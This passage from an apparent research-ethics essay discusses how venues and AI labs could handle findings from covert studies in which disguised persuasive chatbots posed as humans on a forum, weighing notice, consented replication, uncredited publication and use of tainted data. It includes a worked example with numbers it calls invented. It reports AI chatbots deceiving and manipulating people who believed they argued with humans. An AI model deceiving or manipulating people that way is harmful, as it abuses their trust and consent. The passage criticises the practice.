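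If a venue does attach a statement disapproving of a study, it should also explain how someone could have reached the same goal properly, or why nobody should have pursued it. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, gives the same advice to researchers who discuss unethical work with journalists. For the chair's paper, the venue could say that volunteers who had agreed to some deception would have served as well as the forum's members, so that anyone planning a similar study knows what to do instead.

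The chair could also make acceptance conditional on notifying the people affected. Bender (2024) describes how an ethics committee could accept a paper on conditions and then check the final version. With the moderators' help, the authors would tell the forum's members what had happened and let them withdraw their data. They would then repeat the analysis without the withdrawn data. This is the only option that gives the wronged people anything directly, and without it they would go on believing that they had argued with a human.

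Notice might distort the result. Members whom the chatbot persuaded may feel foolish and be more likely to withdraw, which would make the chatbot look less persuasive than it was. For Encore, notice was hardly possible, because the researchers had internet addresses rather than names. The main objection to notice, though, is that a team could deceive people first, apologise later and still get its paper published, which is close to the behaviour that USENIX calls unethical. Members deserve notice whatever the chair decides. If she rejects the paper, however, she can no longer make publication conditional on notice, and would have to ask the authors' university to insist on it.

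Waiting for a replication with consent would avoid relying on the wrongdoing at all. The chair would reject the paper and invite another team to repeat the debates with volunteers. The test at the ICLR workshop shows that researchers can sometimes get such evidence quickly if they ask. But a replication costs money, and waiting for it may leave people unprotected for months. It also needs a venue willing to publish it. USENIX Security stopped accepting replication submissions for 2027, so a consented repeat of a covert study might have trouble getting in there.

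A different team should run the replication. If the original researchers could run it and publish the result, they could use the covert experiment as a pilot study, deceiving a forum to see whether an effect was worth pursuing and recruiting volunteers only if it was. The NeurIPS practice of inviting authors to revise and resubmit could allow this.

### Publication without credit

A venue could instead publish the warning without giving the researchers credit. Suppose the chair rejects the paper, but the conference publishes a two-page notice under its own name. The notice describes how persuasive the chatbot was, how uncertain that estimate is, and what the researchers did to the forum. It leaves out their names so that they can't list it as a publication. The data go into a controlled-access repository, with anything that identifies forum members removed, so that others can check the result.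 The conference gives the researchers' names to their university, because anonymity in the notice should not protect them from discipline.

ICLR already does something similar, though for other reasons. After its decisions, it makes every submission and its reviews public, including those for rejected and withdrawn papers. During the discussion period, anyone who logs in may comment under their own name, so a forum's moderators could reply to the people who had experimented on it. The public would therefore still learn what a rejected covert study had found, and could see why reviewers objected. But the paper would carry its authors' names and other researchers could cite it, so the authors would still get credit for the discovery, though without the prestige of acceptance.

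Current rules elsewhere would make it difficult to publish a notice without names. NeurIPS forbids its chairs to disclose anything about a submission, so the chair could not even warn the chatbot's developer unless the authors agreed. ICLR's code allows disclosure of evidence that someone has broken the law or the code, but only to the appropriate authorities. The ACL requires a paper to name everyone who qualifies as an author, partly so that someone is accountable for its accuracy. USENIX (2026) approved an authorship policy in June that covers pseudonymous papers, but a pseudonym would not be enough here because the authors could reveal themselves once the paper was famous.

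A conference could solve the confidentiality problem by asking authors to agree, when they submit, that the committee may publish their main result without their names if it finds a serious wrong. Researchers with something to hide might then send their papers elsewhere, and the warning would be lost. Those who submitted anyway might still get informal credit, since colleagues usually know who is working on what. The conference would also be publishing results under its own name that it had not produced, so it should release only those its reviewers have checked against the data.

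These drawbacks are worth accepting when the danger is urgent. If nobody would be harmed during the few months a replication takes, the conference should wait for one.

### A worked example

The formula from the discussion of transplant papers can show how these options compare. It weighs what people would lose by relying on ethical research alone, (1 − *r*)*V*, against the harm from further violations, *n* × *h*. The numbers below are all invented.

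Suppose the chair's paper would lead several platforms to look for disguised chatbots. For three years, this would spare 1,000 people a year from being deceived by one, so *V* is 3,000. If conferences generally accepted such papers, each paper would lead to two more covert studies on average, so *n* is 2. Each study would deceive 400 people, so *h* is 400 and the total harm is 800. The example treats every deception as equally bad.

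The value of *r* depends on how soon someone could run a consented replication. Suppose the replication would take a year and then provide 90% of the paper's remaining value. During that year, chatbots would deceive 1,000 people whom the paper would have protected. Over the next two years, the replication would fail to protect another 200. Waiting would therefore leave 1,200 people unprotected, which makes *r* equal to 0.6. Since 1,200 is greater than 800, ordinary publication passes the test.

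Now suppose another team could finish the replication in three months. The loss during the wait falls to 250 people, and the replication later misses 10% of the remaining 2,750, or 275. The total is 525, so *r* is 0.825. Ordinary publication now fails, so the chair should wait, even though the original experiment hasn't changed.

Withholding credit changes the result again. Suppose a notice without names does two-thirds as much good as a full paper, because fewer people read or trust it, but leads to only half a covert study on average. The harm then falls from 800 to 200.

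| Time to replicate | Form of release | People protected | People deceived by imitators | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Ordinary paper | 1,200 | 800 | +400 |
| One year | Notice without credit | 800 | 200 | +600 |
| Three months | Ordinary paper | 525 | 800 | −275 |
| Three months | Notice without credit | 350 | 200 | +150 |

In both cases the notice is better than an ordinary paper or silence, though the ordinary paper would be better if the replication took more than 20 months. With a quick replication, the notice is only slightly better than silence. If the notice inspired one covert study instead of half of one, it would lead to 400 deceptions and prevent only 350.

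The chair could ask researchers who work with volunteers how long a replication would take. She could base *h* on the size of earlier covert studies, though the Zurich accounts posted about 1,500 comments, so 400 may be too low. But *V* and *n* are guesses, because the value of the warning depends on whether platforms would act on it, and nobody has measured how many covert studies one publication inspires. Reddit improved its detection tools after the Zurich experiment without a published paper, which suggests that a private message to a platform may sometimes achieve most of what a paper would.

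The case for the notice depends on how withholding credit affects *n*, which is also a guess. An effect is plausible for academics, but much less so for activists or anonymous hackers, who may want attention for the result and not care whose name is on it.

### What labs should do with tainted findings

An AI company can use a finding without publishing it, so its choices differ from those of a conference or journal. If researchers tell a chatbot's developer about a flaw they found through an unauthorized or deceptive experiment, the developer should fix it, but should not pay for the tip or hire the researchers because of it. The developer should also tell other developers whose models probably share the flaw.

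Developers cannot rely on conferences to make researchers warn them. The ACL requires authors to give the developer at least 30 days' notice before publishing a new technique for making a model misbehave. The rule does not apply if the model misbehaves without any special technique, so it probably would not cover a chatbot that persuades people when asked to.

Citing the study in a safety report, where a company describes its tests of a model, is more questionable. The company has a motive to cite a covert study that makes its model look safe, and it could usually test the same thing with volunteers. But if the study found that the model was more manipulative than the company's own tests had shown, leaving it out would mislead readers. A reasonable rule would let a company cite findings from unauthorized or deceptive studies only as evidence against its own model. The company should also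 explain in the report how the researchers got the result, and begin a test with consenting participants at once.

Training a model on the data is harder to justify than either. The people in the data get nothing, while the company gets a better product and cannot easily remove their words from the model if they later object. Under NeurIPS rules, researchers may use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn only "for the purposes of audit or critical assessment". A company could adopt the same limit for tainted data. For example, it could test whether its software recognises the Zurich accounts' comments as AI-written, but it should not use the comments that earned deltas to train a more persuasive chatbot. The limit is not always clear, because training a detector on the comments is also training on the data. That use is easier to accept if the company gives the detector to the forums that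 need it.

Companies should also bar their staff from putting disguised AI accounts in someone else's community without permission from the people who run it, even where the law allows it. The ban should cover paying a university or contractor to do so, which would be the laundering Grimmelmann describes with the roles reversed. When a company experiments on its own users, people from outside the company should review the plan. That review can be brief for a comparison of two acceptable versions of a product, but it should be thorough for a test of whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it.

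A company can enforce such rules before anyone comes to harm, which conferences can rarely do. The researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that conference ethics committees see a study only after it is over. Two of them said authors could once ask for advice on the ethics of their papers, but the service closed because few people used it. A company can withhold the computers and accounts its researchers need until someone has approved their plan, so it doesn't have to wait for them to ask for advice.
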